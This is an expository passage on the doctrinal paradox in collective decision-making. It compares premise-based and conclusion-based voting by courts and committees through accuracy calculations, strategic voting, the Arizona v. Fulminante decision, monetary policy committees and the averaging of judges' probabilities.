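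The three-judge averages are so close because each procedure is right about half the time when the two disagree. Three judges have a conflict only when each premise passes by two to one. If a premise was as likely to be true as false beforehand, a two-to-one vote for it makes its probability p, the competence of a single judge, because one vote for and one against cancel out. With p = 0.7, both premises are therefore true with probability p² = 0.49, and a finding of liability is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. With a competence above √0.5, or about 0.707, it would be more likely to be right, and the premise-based court would have the better average. With five judges of competence 0.7, the premise-based court is ahead, by 0.850 to 0.836, because a conflict can involve larger majorities for the premises.

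Bovens and Rabinowicz find that the premise-based procedure is more accurate over most of the range, but the conclusion-based procedure does better when the group is small, its members are not very competent and the premises are unlikely to be true. The effect of q is large. The next table assumes three judges of competence 0.7 and adds, for comparison, a court that clears every defendant without hearing the case.

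| Probability q that each premise is true | Premise-based | Conclusion-based | Always clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.871 | 0.895 | 0.910 |
| 0.5 | 0.807 | 0.809 | 0.750 |
| 0.7 | 0.736 | 0.698 | 0.510 |

When q is 0.3, the conclusion-based court is right more often than the premise-based one, but the court that hears no evidence is right more often than either. The conclusion-based procedure therefore does better here because it produces a yes less often and the correct answer is usually no, not because it makes better use of the judges' opinions.

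The model doesn't support the way a conclusion-based court uses those opinions. Suppose judges 1 and 2 accept both premises and judge 3 rejects both. The tallies are two to one for each premise, as in the contract case, and because judgments on P and Q are independent, the probability that both are true is again 0.49. Yet a conclusion-based court finds this defendant liable and clears the one in the contract case. Pettit claimed that the overlap between the majorities isn't a reason for or against anything, and under these assumptions he is right, because only the sizes of the majorities matter.

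A court could also take the size of each majority into account. If three judges with a competence of 0.7 vote unanimously for a premise, it is 93 per cent likely to be true, so if one premise passes unanimously and the other by two to one, both are true with probability 0.65. The most accurate three-judge court would find liability only if both premises passed, at least one of them unanimously. But its average accuracy is 0.8093, against 0.8087 for the conclusion-based court, so the added complexity would hardly be worthwhile. Bovens and Rabinowicz (2004), in *Voting procedures for complex collective decisions*, also examine a "sophisticated" premise-based procedure that uses majority sizes.

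### The threshold at 0.707

When both premises are true, a conclusion-based court can become less accurate as it grows. If each judge's competence p is 0.7, a single judge finds liability with probability 0.490, a court of three with probability 0.485, a court of five with 0.481 and a court of 101 with 0.420. This probability approaches zero as the court grows further. A judge votes for liability only if right about both premises, which happens with probability p². If p² is below one half, the jury theorem works in reverse, and a larger court is more likely to be wrong. If p is above √0.5, p² is above one half and a larger court does better. When at least one premise is false, a larger court also does better, because each judge votes correctly with probability at least 0.75.

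A judge of competence p is right about all k premises with probability pᵏ, so a conclusion-based court becomes reliable as it grows only if p is above the kth root of one half. This threshold is 0.794 for three premises, 0.871 for five and 0.933 for ten. A premise-based court needs only a competence above one half, regardless of the number of premises. Small courts do badly under either procedure. With five true premises and three judges of competence 0.7, the premise-based court finds liability with probability 0.296 and the conclusion-based court with probability 0.075.

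How much this failure matters depends on how often all the premises are true. If five independent premises are each true half the time, all five are true in only one case in 32, so a procedure that gets that case wrong can still be right in most cases. Real cases are rarely a random sample like this, since few people sue when they expect to lose on most of the points they have to prove.

The threshold also affects how often the procedures disagree. List proves that if both premises are true and competence is between 0.5 and √0.5, the probability of a conflict tends to 1 as the group grows. If competence is higher, or at least one premise is false, the probability tends to 0. A conflict in a large group of moderately competent people is therefore strong evidence that both premises are true. With 101 judges of competence 0.7, a conflict occurs 58 per cent of the time when both premises are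 true, and less than twice in 100,000 cases when at least one is false.

List contrasts this with Condorcet's voting cycles. If each voter is even slightly more likely to favour the best of three options than either of the others, the probability of a cycle approaches zero as the electorate grows, whereas similarly modest competence can make a conflict between premises and conclusion almost certain. He cites a study of three environmental propositions on the 1990 California ballot as tentative evidence that such conflicts are likely in practice. Fewer than 6 per cent of the sampled voters supported the winning combination of results. The votes didn't conflict, because no further decision depended on that combination, but they would have if the three results had been the premises for another decision.

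The same results hold under an "or" rule, with true and false exchanged. If neither ground for jurisdiction holds and each judge has a competence of 0.7, a conclusion-based court will tend to take a case it should turn away.

The conclusion-based procedure can do better under other connection rules. Miyashita (2017), in *Binary Collective Choice with Multiple Premises*, proves that under any connection rule, a premise-based group becomes reliable as it grows if its members' competence exceeds one half. A conclusion-based group does so if and only if each member is more likely than not to reach the right conclusion even in the least favourable state of the world. Under a rule that requires at least two of three premises, the least favourable states are those where exactly one or exactly two hold. A member with competence p then reaches the right conclusion with probability p² + 2p(1 − p)²,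 which equals 0.616 when p is 0.7. This probability exceeds one half whenever p does, so under that rule the conclusion-based procedure needs no more competence than the premise-based one to become reliable.

### Right for the right reasons

All these figures count a verdict as correct however the court reached it. For example, if a defendant did the act but the contract allowed it, a premise-based court would still reach the correct verdict by clearing her, even if it wrongly found that she never did the act and that the contract forbade it.

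Bovens and Rabinowicz therefore also use a stricter standard, under which a group must be right for the right reasons. For a premise-based court, this means judging both premises correctly, which has probability m² in every state of the world. A conclusion-based court doesn't rule on the premises, so the test is whether a majority of its members judge both correctly, which has probability M(p²). With three judges of competence 0.7, these probabilities are 0.615 and 0.485.

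By this standard, the premise-based procedure is never worse, whatever the group's size or competence. If the same majority is right about both premises, a majority is right about each. The reverse doesn't hold, because the majorities may consist of different people. In a very large group with competence between 0.5 and √0.5, the premise-based procedure almost always meets the standard, while the conclusion-based procedure almost never does.

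The stricter standard lowers the premise-based court's figures too. When exactly one premise is true, the three-judge court reaches the right verdict with probability 0.831, but for the right reasons with probability only 0.615. About a quarter of its correct verdicts rest on at least one false finding. These false findings do little harm if the case ends there, but they matter if the court treats them as settled in a later dispute about the same contract.

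Bovens and Rabinowicz point out that someone who wants a group to have knowledge, and not just true opinions, may prefer the stricter standard. They also note a reply from *reliabilism*, the view that knowledge is true belief that comes from a reliable method. On this view, the conclusion-based procedure may be the better source of knowledge wherever it is more reliable.

### False convictions and false acquittals

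Overall accuracy gives equal weight to two kinds of mistake, but the procedures are prone to different ones. With three judges of competence 0.7, when only one premise is true, the premise-based court wrongly finds the defendant liable with probability 0.169, compared with 0.114 for the conclusion-based court. The premise-based court wrongly clears a liable defendant with probability 0.385, compared with 0.515 for the conclusion-based court.

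Miyashita shows how far this pattern extends. He considers any voting rule under which extra support never hurts a proposition and no single member can block a result that everyone else supports, and any connection rule under which accepting more premises never turns a yes into a no. A yes from the conclusion-based procedure then guarantees a yes from the premise-based procedure if and only if the connection rule is an "and" rule, and the reverse guarantee holds if and only if it is an "or" rule.

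Half of the "and" result is familiar from majority voting, since the conclusion can't have more support than any of its premises. The other half is that no other connection rule always leans in this direction. In Miyashita's example, five voters compare two parties on diplomacy, welfare and energy, and each prefers the party that does better on at least two of the three.

| | Diplomacy | Welfare | Energy | Prefers party A |
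|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | A | A | B | yes |
| Voter 2 | A | B | A | yes |
| Voter 3 | B | A | A | yes |
| Voters 4 and 5 | B | B | B | no |
| Majority | B | B | B | yes |

A vote on the parties elects A, although B wins on every issue. Swapping A and B throughout the table reverses both results, so neither procedure always favours A.

When the law requires every element of an offence, a court that wants to avoid false convictions should vote on the verdict, and one that wants to avoid false acquittals should vote on the elements. This advice doesn't depend on the judges' competence or the independence of their votes, because any set of opinions that leads to conviction in a vote on the verdict also does so in a vote on the elements. In *Premise-based vs conclusion-based collective choice*, a later version of the work, Miyashita (2021) adds that this relationship is useful to anyone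 who wants a particular verdict and controls only what the group votes on.

Whether a court should accept more false convictions to avoid false acquittals depends on how bad each is. In *The doctrinal paradox*, Alabert and Farré (2018) study this trade-off with a method engineers devised for judging signal detectors. They weight the probability of a false yes by w and the probability of a false no by 1 − w. A false yes can arise in three states of the world, so they use its probability in the worst case, where exactly one premise is true.

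If w is one half or less, the premise-based procedure is better for every odd number of judges and every competence above one half. The conclusion-based procedure had the slightly higher average earlier, 0.809 against 0.807, because that average gave the state in which both premises are true a weight of only one quarter. Alabert and Farré's equal weighting gives that state a weight of one half, and the weighted error is then 0.277 for the premise-based court and 0.314 for the conclusion-based court.

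If a false yes is worse than a false no, which procedure is better depends on the judges' competence, p, and on w, the weight given to a false yes (a false no gets 1 − w). With three judges, the premise-based procedure is better if p is greater than w, and the two are equally good if p equals w. For example, if a false conviction is four times as bad as a false acquittal, w is 0.8, and at a competence of 0.7 the conclusion-based court has the lower weighted error, 0.194 against 0.213. With more than three judges, the premise-based procedure is better even when p is somewhat below w. With 101 judges of competence 0.7, a false conviction would have to be more than 40,000 times as bad as a false acquittal for the conclusion-based procedure to be better. That figure depends on the assumption that the judges vote independently, so it is a poor guide to any real body of 101 people.

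Alabert and Farré also test a rule they call "path-by-path", which under an "and" rule is the same as the median rule except when there are ties. With equal weights, its accuracy falls between that of the premise-based and conclusion-based procedures for seven or more judges, and for three or five judges it always agrees with the conclusion-based procedure. They suggest that their method in a sense solves the doctrinal paradox, since it identifies the best rule for a given competence and weighting, but a court has no list of true verdicts from which to measure its competence.

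### When some judges, or some questions, are better than others

Bovens and Rabinowicz note that the jury theorem still holds when members differ in competence, as long as their average is above one half. Differences in competence between the premises matter more. A large conclusion-based court will find liability when it should if the product of the two competences exceeds one half. Judges with a competence of 0.9 on the facts and 0.6 on the contract are each right about both with probability 0.54, so the court will reach the right verdict in such cases even though 0.6 is below the threshold of 0.707.

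A premise-based court is vulnerable when its members tend to get a premise wrong. Suppose each judge has a 0.9 probability of being right about P but only 0.45 about Q, perhaps because the contract contains a misleading clause. If P is true and Q is false, a large premise-based court will almost certainly accept both and wrongly find the defendant liable. Each judge accepts both premises with probability 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495, so a large enough conclusion-based court will clear her by a narrow margin.

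Competence also depends on how the court divides the question. Let S be the proposition that P and Q are either both true or both false. If judges have a competence of 0.7 on P and on Q, they are right about S with probability 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58, because they can be right about both premises or wrong about both. A court of three that votes on P and S will find a liable defendant liable with probability 0.541, compared with 0.615 if it votes on P and Q. The choice of premises matters less to accuracy in a very large court, since 0.58 is still above one half.

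The comparison depends most on the assumption that a judge who is right about one premise is no more likely to be right about the other. Suppose instead that each judge has a 40 per cent chance of understanding the whole case and being right about both premises, and otherwise tosses a coin for each. She is still right about each premise with probability 0.7, but her probability of being right about both rises from 0.49 to 0.55. On a court of three such judges, with q at 0.5, the conclusion-based procedure has an average accuracy of 0.848 and the premise-based procedure 0.825. The conclusion-based procedure was also more accurate under independence, but by less than a tenth as much.

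The overlap between the majorities also becomes informative. In the contract case, both premises are now true with probability 0.31. If two judges accept both premises and the third rejects both, the probability is 0.70, because two judges agreeing on every point suggests that they know the case. It now makes sense for the conclusion-based court to reach different verdicts on these two profiles. Pettit's claim that the overlap is irrelevant holds only if skill on one question is unrelated to skill on the other.

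Specialization can instead favor the premise-based procedure. Suppose half the judges are experts on the facts and half on contracts, with competence 0.9 on their own subject and 0.5 on the other. Average competence on each premise is again 0.7, but each judge has only a 0.45 chance of being right about both. When both premises are true, a large conclusion-based court will usually clear the defendant, while a large premise-based court will almost always find her liable.

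### When judges share the same sources

Judges who hear the same witnesses tend to make the same mistakes, which weakens the case for majority voting under either procedure. Bovens and Rabinowicz cite work by David Estlund showing that a majority can still be more trustworthy than one voter when opinion leaders influence everyone, as long as their influence isn't too strong.

Suppose that in half of all cases every judge adopts the opinions of the same expert, who has a competence of 0.7 on each premise. In the other half, the judges vote independently with the same competence. When the judges all follow the expert, their judgment sets are identical, so the two procedures agree and are only as accurate as the expert.

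| Both premises true, 101 judges | Premise-based | Conclusion-based |
|---|---|---|
| Always independent | over 0.999 | 0.420 |
| Follow the expert in half of cases | 0.745 | 0.455 |
| Always follow the expert | 0.490 | 0.490 |

In the middle row, adding judges cannot raise the premise-based court's accuracy above 0.745, because the expert misjudges at least one premise in 51 per cent of the cases in which everyone follows him. The premise-based procedure's advantage halves, from 0.58 to 0.29. Shared sources like this expert make conflicts rarer and the choice of procedure less important, but under an "and" rule they can't change which procedure produces more false convictions.

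## How judges, committees and voters behave under each procedure

The accuracy figures above assume that all the judges vote as they believe. But in the contract case, judge 2, who accepts P and rejects Q, can get a premise-based court to clear the defendant by voting against P. Only judge 1 would then support P. Judge 3 could get the same result by voting against Q.

### Caring about the reasons or about the verdict

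Whether judge 2 gains by this depends on what she wants from the court. In *Strategy-Proof Judgment Aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2007) distinguish *reason-oriented* members, who want the group's judgments on the premises to match their own, from *outcome-oriented* members, who care only about the conclusion.

A reason-oriented judge 2 would vote honestly. The court would then agree with her about P but not Q, whereas if she voted against P, it would disagree with her about both. The same reasoning applies whenever a group takes a separate majority vote on each premise, because a vote for P can't make P fail and has no effect on Q. The premise-based procedure is therefore *strategy-proof* for reason-oriented members, meaning none can do better by misreporting an opinion.

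The premise-based procedure isn't strategy-proof for outcome-oriented members. Under an "and" rule, a judge who wants the defendant cleared never hurts her chances of getting that verdict by voting against both premises, since every extra "no" makes liability less likely. Likewise, a judge who wants the defendant found liable can safely vote for both. If all three judges in the contract case vote this way, judge 1 supports both premises and judges 2 and 3 oppose both, so each premise fails by two to one, the same tally as on the verdict. Dietrich and List conclude that the two procedures are strategically equivalent for outcome-oriented members, because they lead to the same judgments in equilibrium, where no member can gain by changing only her own vote.

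Both procedures give the same verdict, but the premise-based court also records findings on the premises. When its judges are outcome-oriented, it announces that the defendant didn't do the act and that the contract didn't forbid it, although two of the three judges think she did it and two think the contract forbade it. This is a problem for Pettit's argument that voting on premises lets outsiders hold a group to its reasons. That argument works only if members care about the reasons, or at least have to defend their votes on them in public.

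In a premise-based court under an "and" rule, a judge who thinks the defendant liable accepts both premises, so she does best by voting honestly. Only judges who accept one premise and reject the other can gain by voting dishonestly, and they all want the defendant cleared. Strategic voting can therefore only push the court towards "no", which removes its tendency to find more defendants liable than a conclusion-based court would. Under an "or" rule, strategic voting pushes the court towards "yes".

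Under some connection rules, an outcome-oriented member has no vote that is best regardless of how the others vote. Suppose a country should expand its army if it faces a threat from the north or from the south, but not if it faces both, because it couldn't fight on two fronts anyway. A minister who wants the expansion should vote "yes" on the northern threat if the majority will reject the southern one, and "no" if the majority will accept it, so she has to guess how her colleagues will vote.

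### How hard it is to find the right lie

With many premises and a complicated connection rule, a member may be unable to work out which false ballot would help her. Endriss and colleagues study this problem for members who want the group's judgment set to differ from their own on as few propositions as possible. By that measure, judge 2 gains nothing by lying in the contract case. If she votes honestly, the court disagrees with her about Q and R, and if she votes against P, it disagrees with her about P and Q. Lying is worthwhile only if she cares more about the verdict than about premise P.

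They prove that deciding whether a member can gain by misreporting to a premise-based group is *NP-complete*, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. Their proof needs only three members. The first two disagree about every premise except one, which they both reject, so the third member decides every other premise. She wants the group to accept a conclusion that now holds only if a complicated formula is true, so she has to find answers to the premises that make it true. The agenda contains many equivalent versions of the conclusion, so getting it accepted outweighs any number of false answers about the premises.

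The proof that manipulation is computationally hard offers a real group little protection. It concerns the worst case, and Endriss and colleagues themselves warn against reading too much into such results. Under an "and" rule, a member who cares only about defeating the conclusion can vote against every premise without any calculation. Not knowing how others will vote is probably a bigger obstacle. The proof assumes that a manipulator knows this exactly, but few committee members do.

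### Judges who want the same thing

So far, the judges have misreported because they wanted different verdicts. Judges who all want the correct verdict may also have reason to misreport.

Suppose that judge 2 wants only the right verdict, that each judge has a competence of 0.7 on each premise, and that each premise is equally likely beforehand to be true or false. The evidence she has seen supports P but not Q, which she thinks is false. Her vote on P can change the verdict only if her colleagues split on P and both accept Q. If she votes honestly in that case, each premise passes by two votes to one, and by the earlier calculation the probability that the defendant is liable is only 0.49. She should therefore vote against P, even though she thinks it is true.

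A member's vote matters only when it is *pivotal*, and from that she can infer something about what the others have seen. Economists have studied this effect in jury voting since the 1990s. *Premise-Based versus Outcome-Based Information Aggregation* (de Clippel and Eliaz, 2013) applies it to the choice between voting on premises and voting on the conclusion. In its model, each member receives a noisy signal about which premises are true, and members' signals are independent given the true state of the world. Members accept the same connection rule and agree on how bad a false yes and a false no are. The group votes without discussion, either on each premise or on the outcome, with the same threshold in both cases.

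Their first result is that members voting on the premises can achieve in equilibrium whatever they could achieve in equilibrium by voting on the outcome. For an "and" rule, the proof uses the ballots that outcome-oriented judges cast. Members who would have voted "yes" on the outcome vote for every premise, and those who would have voted "no" vote against every premise. Nobody gains by casting a more complicated ballot, because when each of the others votes for all the premises or against all of them, any ballot has the same effect as a plain "yes" or "no". The result holds for any number of members, any connection rule, any pattern of signals and any supermajority threshold short of unanimity. So the best equilibrium under the premise-based procedure is at least as good as the best one under the conclusion-based procedure, though members won't necessarily reach it.

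Sometimes the premise-based procedure is strictly better. In de Clippel and Eliaz's example, three people should say yes if at least two of three premises are true. With probability 0.4, only the first and third premises are true. In that state, each person sees the truth with probability 1/2, sees only the first premise as true with probability 1/4, and sees only the third as true with probability 1/4. In every other state, everyone sees the truth. Those other states include one where only the first premise is true and one where only the third is, each with probability 0.15.

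Someone who sees only the first premise as true can't tell whether she has missed the third. If the group votes on the outcome, her best strategy is to vote "yes" one time in five, and the group then errs 17.2 per cent of the time. If the group votes honestly on the premises, it errs 12.5 per cent of the time. The improvement comes from profiles like the contract case. Suppose one person sees both premises as true, a second sees only the first and a third sees only the third. If they voted honestly on the outcome, "no" would win two to one. Voting on the premises correctly passes both, because people can see different things only when both premises are true. Voting on premises still wastes some information. If two people see only the first premise and one sees only the third, their signals together prove both true, but the third premise gets only one vote and fails.

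### How large groups make up for a simpler ballot

De Clippel and Eliaz's other main result is that this advantage almost always fades as the group grows. This seems to contradict the earlier figures for 101 judges with a competence of 0.7, who almost always found a liable defendant liable if they voted on the premises but did so with a probability of only 0.420 if they voted on the verdict.

Unlike those judges, strategic judges wouldn't vote honestly. A strategic judge among the 101 knows that her vote changes the verdict only if the other hundred split evenly. If both premises are true, each of the others votes for liability with probability 0.49, so an even split is plausible. If only one is true, the probability is 0.21, and an even split is almost impossible. So whenever her vote counts, the defendant is almost certainly liable, even if her own evidence tells against both premises.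 She should therefore vote for liability, but if everyone reasoned this way and always voted for it, the court would find every defendant liable.

The solution is for judges to sometimes vote against their own evidence. Suppose judges who accept both premises always vote for liability, and the others vote for it one time in five. The table shows the probability that a judge votes for liability.

| True premises | Honest votes | With one "no" in five changed to "yes" |
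|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.490 | 0.592 |
| One | 0.210 | 0.368 |
| Neither | 0.090 | 0.272 |

Only the top row is now above one half, so a large enough court will almost always be right. With 101 judges, the probability of finding a liable defendant liable rises from 0.42 to about 0.97, and the court wrongly finds a defendant liable less than 1 per cent of the time. These voting rates may not be an equilibrium. But de Clippel and Eliaz use Andrew McLennan's theorem that, when everyone has the same goal, the best strategy that all members could share is an equilibrium. So there is an equilibrium that does at least as well.

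In general, each member votes "yes" with a probability that depends on their signal. These probabilities must make the expected share of "yes" votes higher than the threshold in every state where yes is correct and lower than the threshold in every other state. De Clippel and Eliaz show that such probabilities exist whenever the states' signal distributions are linearly independent, meaning that no state's distribution is a weighted combination of the others'. Almost all possible patterns of signals meet this condition.

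They also construct an exception, again with three premises of which at least two must be true. Suppose the group should say yes in two possible states and no in a third, and each member receives either signal A or signal B. The share receiving A is 80 per cent in the first state, 20 per cent in the second and 50 per cent in the third. However members vote on seeing A or B, the share of "yes" votes in the third state is the average of the shares in the first two. If both of those are above the threshold, the average is too, and the group wrongly says yes in the third state. Voting on the premises avoids this, because members can treat signal A as support for one premise and signal B as support for another.

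The claim that the gain is marginal in large groups therefore depends on voters knowing their colleagues' competence and the prior probability of each premise, and voting against their own opinion at about the right rate. A group of 101 judges seem unlikely to do this and more likely to vote honestly, in which case the large gap in the earlier figures remains. If they did share a goal, they would also do better to discuss the evidence before voting, which the model excludes.

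### Changing the rule so that members can be honest

De Clippel and Eliaz hold the voting rule fixed and let the members adapt to it. In *Judgment aggregation in search for the truth* (2014), Bozbay, Dietrich and Peters instead look for rules that use all the members' information efficiently when everyone votes honestly. By McLennan's theorem, honest voting is an equilibrium under such rules. Bozbay and coauthors find that in some but not all cases, the group should use a quota for each issue.

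As calculated earlier, the most accurate rule for the three-judge court with a competence of 0.7 is to find the defendant liable only if both premises pass and at least one passes unanimously. No pair of quotas does this, because two votes for Q must be enough when P has three votes but not when P has two. Under the most accurate rule, judge 2 no longer has any reason to vote against P, because the court clears the defendant anyway if both premises pass by two to one.

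Under this approach, the rule's designer does the calculations instead of the members. De Clippel and Eliaz object that the designer has to know the competences and probabilities precisely and change the rule whenever these change. When a suitable pair of quotas exists, it is unique, so an approximate guess may not work.

The approach also depends on the issues being independent. In *Truth-tracking judgment aggregation over interconnected issues*, Bozbay (2015) considers two issues that can't both be false. In one of her examples, the European Commission must judge whether a candidate country has met certain political criteria and whether its economy is unstable, assuming that a country that hasn't met the criteria will have an unstable economy. The Commission will provide extra funds only if both claims are true. There is always a rule that makes honest voting efficient when the two issues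 are independent, but almost never when they are connected.

The trouble comes from members with contradictory evidence. A commissioner may have one source suggesting that the criteria weren't met and another suggesting that the economy is stable. She can't report both, so she drops one, and her ballot looks the same as that of a colleague who had consistent evidence for the same claims. Because she could have dropped either, the rule can't safely distinguish a ballot that accepts only the first claim from one that accepts only the second. It can depend only on which members accept both. Bozbay proves that this information is never enough if members want every judgment to be correct. If they only want the right action, it is enough in a few cases, and the rule must then require unanimity to accept both claims. A group that votes on its premises therefore has a reason besides consistency to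 choose independent premises.

### Justice Kennedy's vote

The US Supreme Court faced a real version of the contract case in *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991). Oreste Fulminante was in prison for another offence when he confessed to murdering his stepdaughter. He confessed to Anthony Sarivola, a fellow prisoner and paid FBI informant who had offered to protect him from other prisoners if he told the truth. An Arizona court admitted the confession as evidence, convicted Fulminante and sentenced him to death. The Arizona Supreme Court ordered a new trial, and the state appealed.

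The justices had to decide three issues.

1. Had Sarivola coerced the confession?
2. If so, does the *harmless-error* doctrine apply to coerced confessions? This doctrine lets a conviction stand despite a mistake at the trial if the mistake clearly made no difference to the result.
3. If it does, was admitting this confession harmless?

Fulminante was entitled to a new trial if his confession was coerced and the error of admitting it was either not open to harmless-error review or not harmless.

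| | Coerced? | Doctrine applies? | Harmless? | What these answers imply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, Marshall, Blackmun, Stevens | yes | no | no | new trial |
| Scalia | yes | yes | yes | conviction stands |
| Rehnquist, O'Connor | no | yes | yes | conviction stands |
| Kennedy | no | yes | no | conviction stands |
| Souter | no | yes | no view given | conviction stands |
| Majority | yes, 5–4 | yes, 5–4 | no, 5–3 | conviction stands, 5–4 |

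If each justice had voted for the result implied by their own answers, the conviction would have stood by five votes to four. But the majority answers on the three issues required a new trial.

The last two issues can be combined into one premise, that admitting a coerced confession in this case would be grounds for a new trial. Five justices accepted that premise (White's group and Kennedy), and five accepted that the confession was coerced (White's group and Scalia), but only four accepted both. On a nine-member court, these votes meet List's condition for a conflict. Souter's silence on harmlessness doesn't change this, because the premise has five votes without him.

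Kennedy resolved the conflict by accepting, for the purposes of this case, the finding of five of his colleagues that the confession was coerced. He wrote that he disagreed with it and that the trial court had made no mistake by admitting the confession, but he thought the Arizona court needed a clear mandate in a capital case. He then agreed that the error wasn't harmless, since a full confession is likely to have a powerful effect on a jury. He voted for a new trial, and Fulminante got one by five votes to four.

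Kennedy did the reverse of what judge 2 does when she votes against P. She misreports her view of a premise to get the verdict she wants, whereas he stated his view of every premise openly and then voted for a verdict that his own views didn't support. Models in which members care only about the verdict, or only about the premises, don't describe him well. He seems to have wanted the Court's judgment to follow from its findings, which is close to what Pettit means by collectivising reason. The Court as a whole never adopted the premise-based procedure. Of the five justices whose answers supported the conviction, only Kennedy followed it, but the vote was so close that his was enough to decide the case.

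### Voting on how to vote

It is unsatisfactory for a death sentence to depend on one justice's private choice of procedure. Kornhauser and Sager proposed in 1993 that a court should vote on which procedure to use and give reasons for its choice. This would at least make the choice collective and public, and it would let the court choose different procedures for different cases. A court setting doctrine for lower courts has more reason to vote on the issues than one whose ruling will affect only the parties.

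The most obvious objection to letting judges vote on the procedure is that they will usually know which verdict each procedure leads to. In *Fulminante*, five justices held views that supported the conviction. If all five had cared only about that result, they would have chosen a vote on the verdict by five to four, and the conviction would have stood. The vote on procedure would then in effect have been a vote on the verdict. If Kennedy had voted on procedure as he voted in the actual case, the justices would have chosen to decide issue by issue, also by five to four. Kennedy would still have determined the procedure, although the proposal would have changed who was formally responsible for the choice.

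A court could try to prevent this by choosing the procedure before anyone reveals an opinion on the case, but a judge who leans towards one side would still know which procedure to support. Under an "and" rule, a vote on the premises can only favour the claimant, whatever her colleagues think. A rule fixed for all cases would be harder to exploit, and lawyers would know in advance which questions they had to win, but the court would lose the flexibility that made the proposal attractive.

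Choosing a procedure can also lead to a regress. Judges may disagree about the reasons for preferring a procedure just as they disagree about the reasons for a verdict, so a majority could accept each premise of the argument for voting issue by issue while a majority rejects its conclusion. In practice, a court can stop the regress after one step by counting votes on the procedure. But it would then be using the conclusion-based procedure to decide whether to adopt it, and someone who objects to deciding by verdicts alone could fairly object to this too.

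### Committees that set interest rates

*The Discursive Dilemma in Monetary Policy* (Claussen and Røisland, 2010) extends the problem to central banks' monetary policy committees, which have to choose a number. It compares a committee that votes directly on the interest rate with one that votes on the assessments behind it and derives the rate from the results.

When the options are numbers, majority voting tends to select the *median*, the position with equally many members on either side, because a majority prefers it to any higher or lower number. Suppose three members agree that the interest rate should rise by the sum of two amounts, both in percentage points, one to restrain inflation and one to cool an overheating economy.

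| | For inflation | For overheating | Rise in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Member 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Member 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Median | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The committee raises the rate by half a point if it votes on the rate directly, but by a full point if it votes on the two assessments, because the two medians add up to 1.0. The contract case has the same pattern and the same opportunity for strategic voting. If member 2 claims to see no need to restrain inflation, the median for inflation falls to zero and the committee raises the rate by half a point, as she wants.

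This case differs from the contract case in two ways. First, the conflict can go in either direction. If member 1 saw no need for any rise, both medians would be zero and a committee voting on its assessments would leave the rate alone, while a direct vote would still raise it by half a point. Second, the size of the disagreement matters. A committee can ignore a difference of a tenth of a point between the two procedures, but a court must find a defendant either liable or not liable.

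If committee members disagree about only one assessment, and all think a higher figure calls for a higher rate, voting on the assessment and voting on the rate lead to the same decision, because the member with the median assessment also wants the median rate. If they disagree about two or more assessments, the two procedures can lead to different decisions whenever different members hold the median positions. The choice of procedure matters to a central bank that has to explain itself, because a committee that votes only on the rate may publish a decision that doesn't follow from its majority view of the economy.

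### Which procedure people say they prefer

Judges and central bankers rarely get to choose between the two procedures in the abstract. The psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon gave people that choice in experiments reported in *How Do Individuals Solve the Doctrinal Paradox in Collective Decisions?* (2007) and *Behavioral Evidence for Framing Effects in the Resolution of the Doctrinal Paradox* (2010). In the later paper, he found that the procedure people choose depends on how the problem is framed.

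Once someone knows how the members voted, choosing a procedure also means choosing a verdict. A description that makes one verdict seem kinder or safer can therefore change the choice of someone who has no opinion about procedures, so such shifts don't show that people are confused about procedures. To find out whether people value a procedure for its own sake, an experimenter would have to ask them before they knew which verdict it would produce.

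Sekiguchi's work suggests that a person's position in the group matters too, since people who hold minority opinions tend to favour the conclusion-based procedure. The contract case illustrates one possible reason. Only judge 3 rejects P, so her doubt has no effect when the court votes on the premises. When the court votes on the verdict, she and judge 2 form a majority despite having different doubts.

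Studies in which people judge an imagined case can't show how they would act as members of a real group. Someone who thinks a court should vote on the premises may still misreport her view of one to get the verdict she wants. An invented case also lacks the things that make the choice hard for a court: later cases that depend on it, a losing party who demands an explanation, and colleagues to face the next day. Even a widespread preference for a procedure isn't evidence that it gets more answers right.

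## Pooling degrees of belief and values separately

In the courts described so far, a judge who is 90 per cent sure of a premise casts the same vote as a colleague who is barely persuaded. A court could preserve that difference by combining the judges' probabilities instead of their votes, which theorists call *pooling*. Pooling removes the contradiction between premises and conclusion as long as the court can leave its opinions as numbers, but the court still has to choose whether to pool opinions of the premises or of the conclusion.

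### Averaging the judges' probabilities

Suppose each judge in the contract case reports how likely each premise is and treats P and Q as *independent events*, meaning that learning whether the defendant did the act wouldn't change the judge's opinion about what the contract forbade. (This differs from the independence condition on aggregation rules.) Each judge can then multiply the two probabilities to get the probability of liability.

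| | P | Q | R: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Judge 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Judge 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Average | 0.633 | 0.633 | 0.33 |

A court that pools conclusions averages the last column and gets 0.33, while one that pools premises averages each of the first two columns, multiplies the results and gets 0.40.

The three averages in the bottom row are consistent with one another. Each judge divides a total probability of 1 among four possibilities: both premises are true, only P is, only Q is, or neither is. The averages for these are about 0.330, 0.303, 0.303 and 0.063, which add up to 1 apart from rounding, and the first two add up to the 0.633 for P. Averaging always preserves consistency in this way, because the laws of probability require certain sums to match, and sums that match for every judge also match for the average. If a yes counts as 1 and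 a no as 0, the original yes-or-no judgments also have coherent averages, 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. The contradiction appears only when the court rounds each of these to a verdict.

List points out that averaging degrees of belief satisfies the numerical counterparts of all the conditions that, by the List–Pettit theorem, no yes-or-no rule can satisfy together. Kevin McConway proved in 1981 that if the group assigns coherent probabilities to every "and", "or" and "not" combination of its propositions, weighted averages are the only rules that satisfy independence and keep any certainty that all the members share.

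### What the average assumes about the judges

Every judge thinks P has no bearing on Q, but averaging their opinions makes the court's probability for Q depend on P. That probability is 0.33/0.633 = 0.52 if P is true and 0.303/0.367 = 0.83 if P is false. If the court learned that the defendant did the act, it would become less confident that the contract forbade it.

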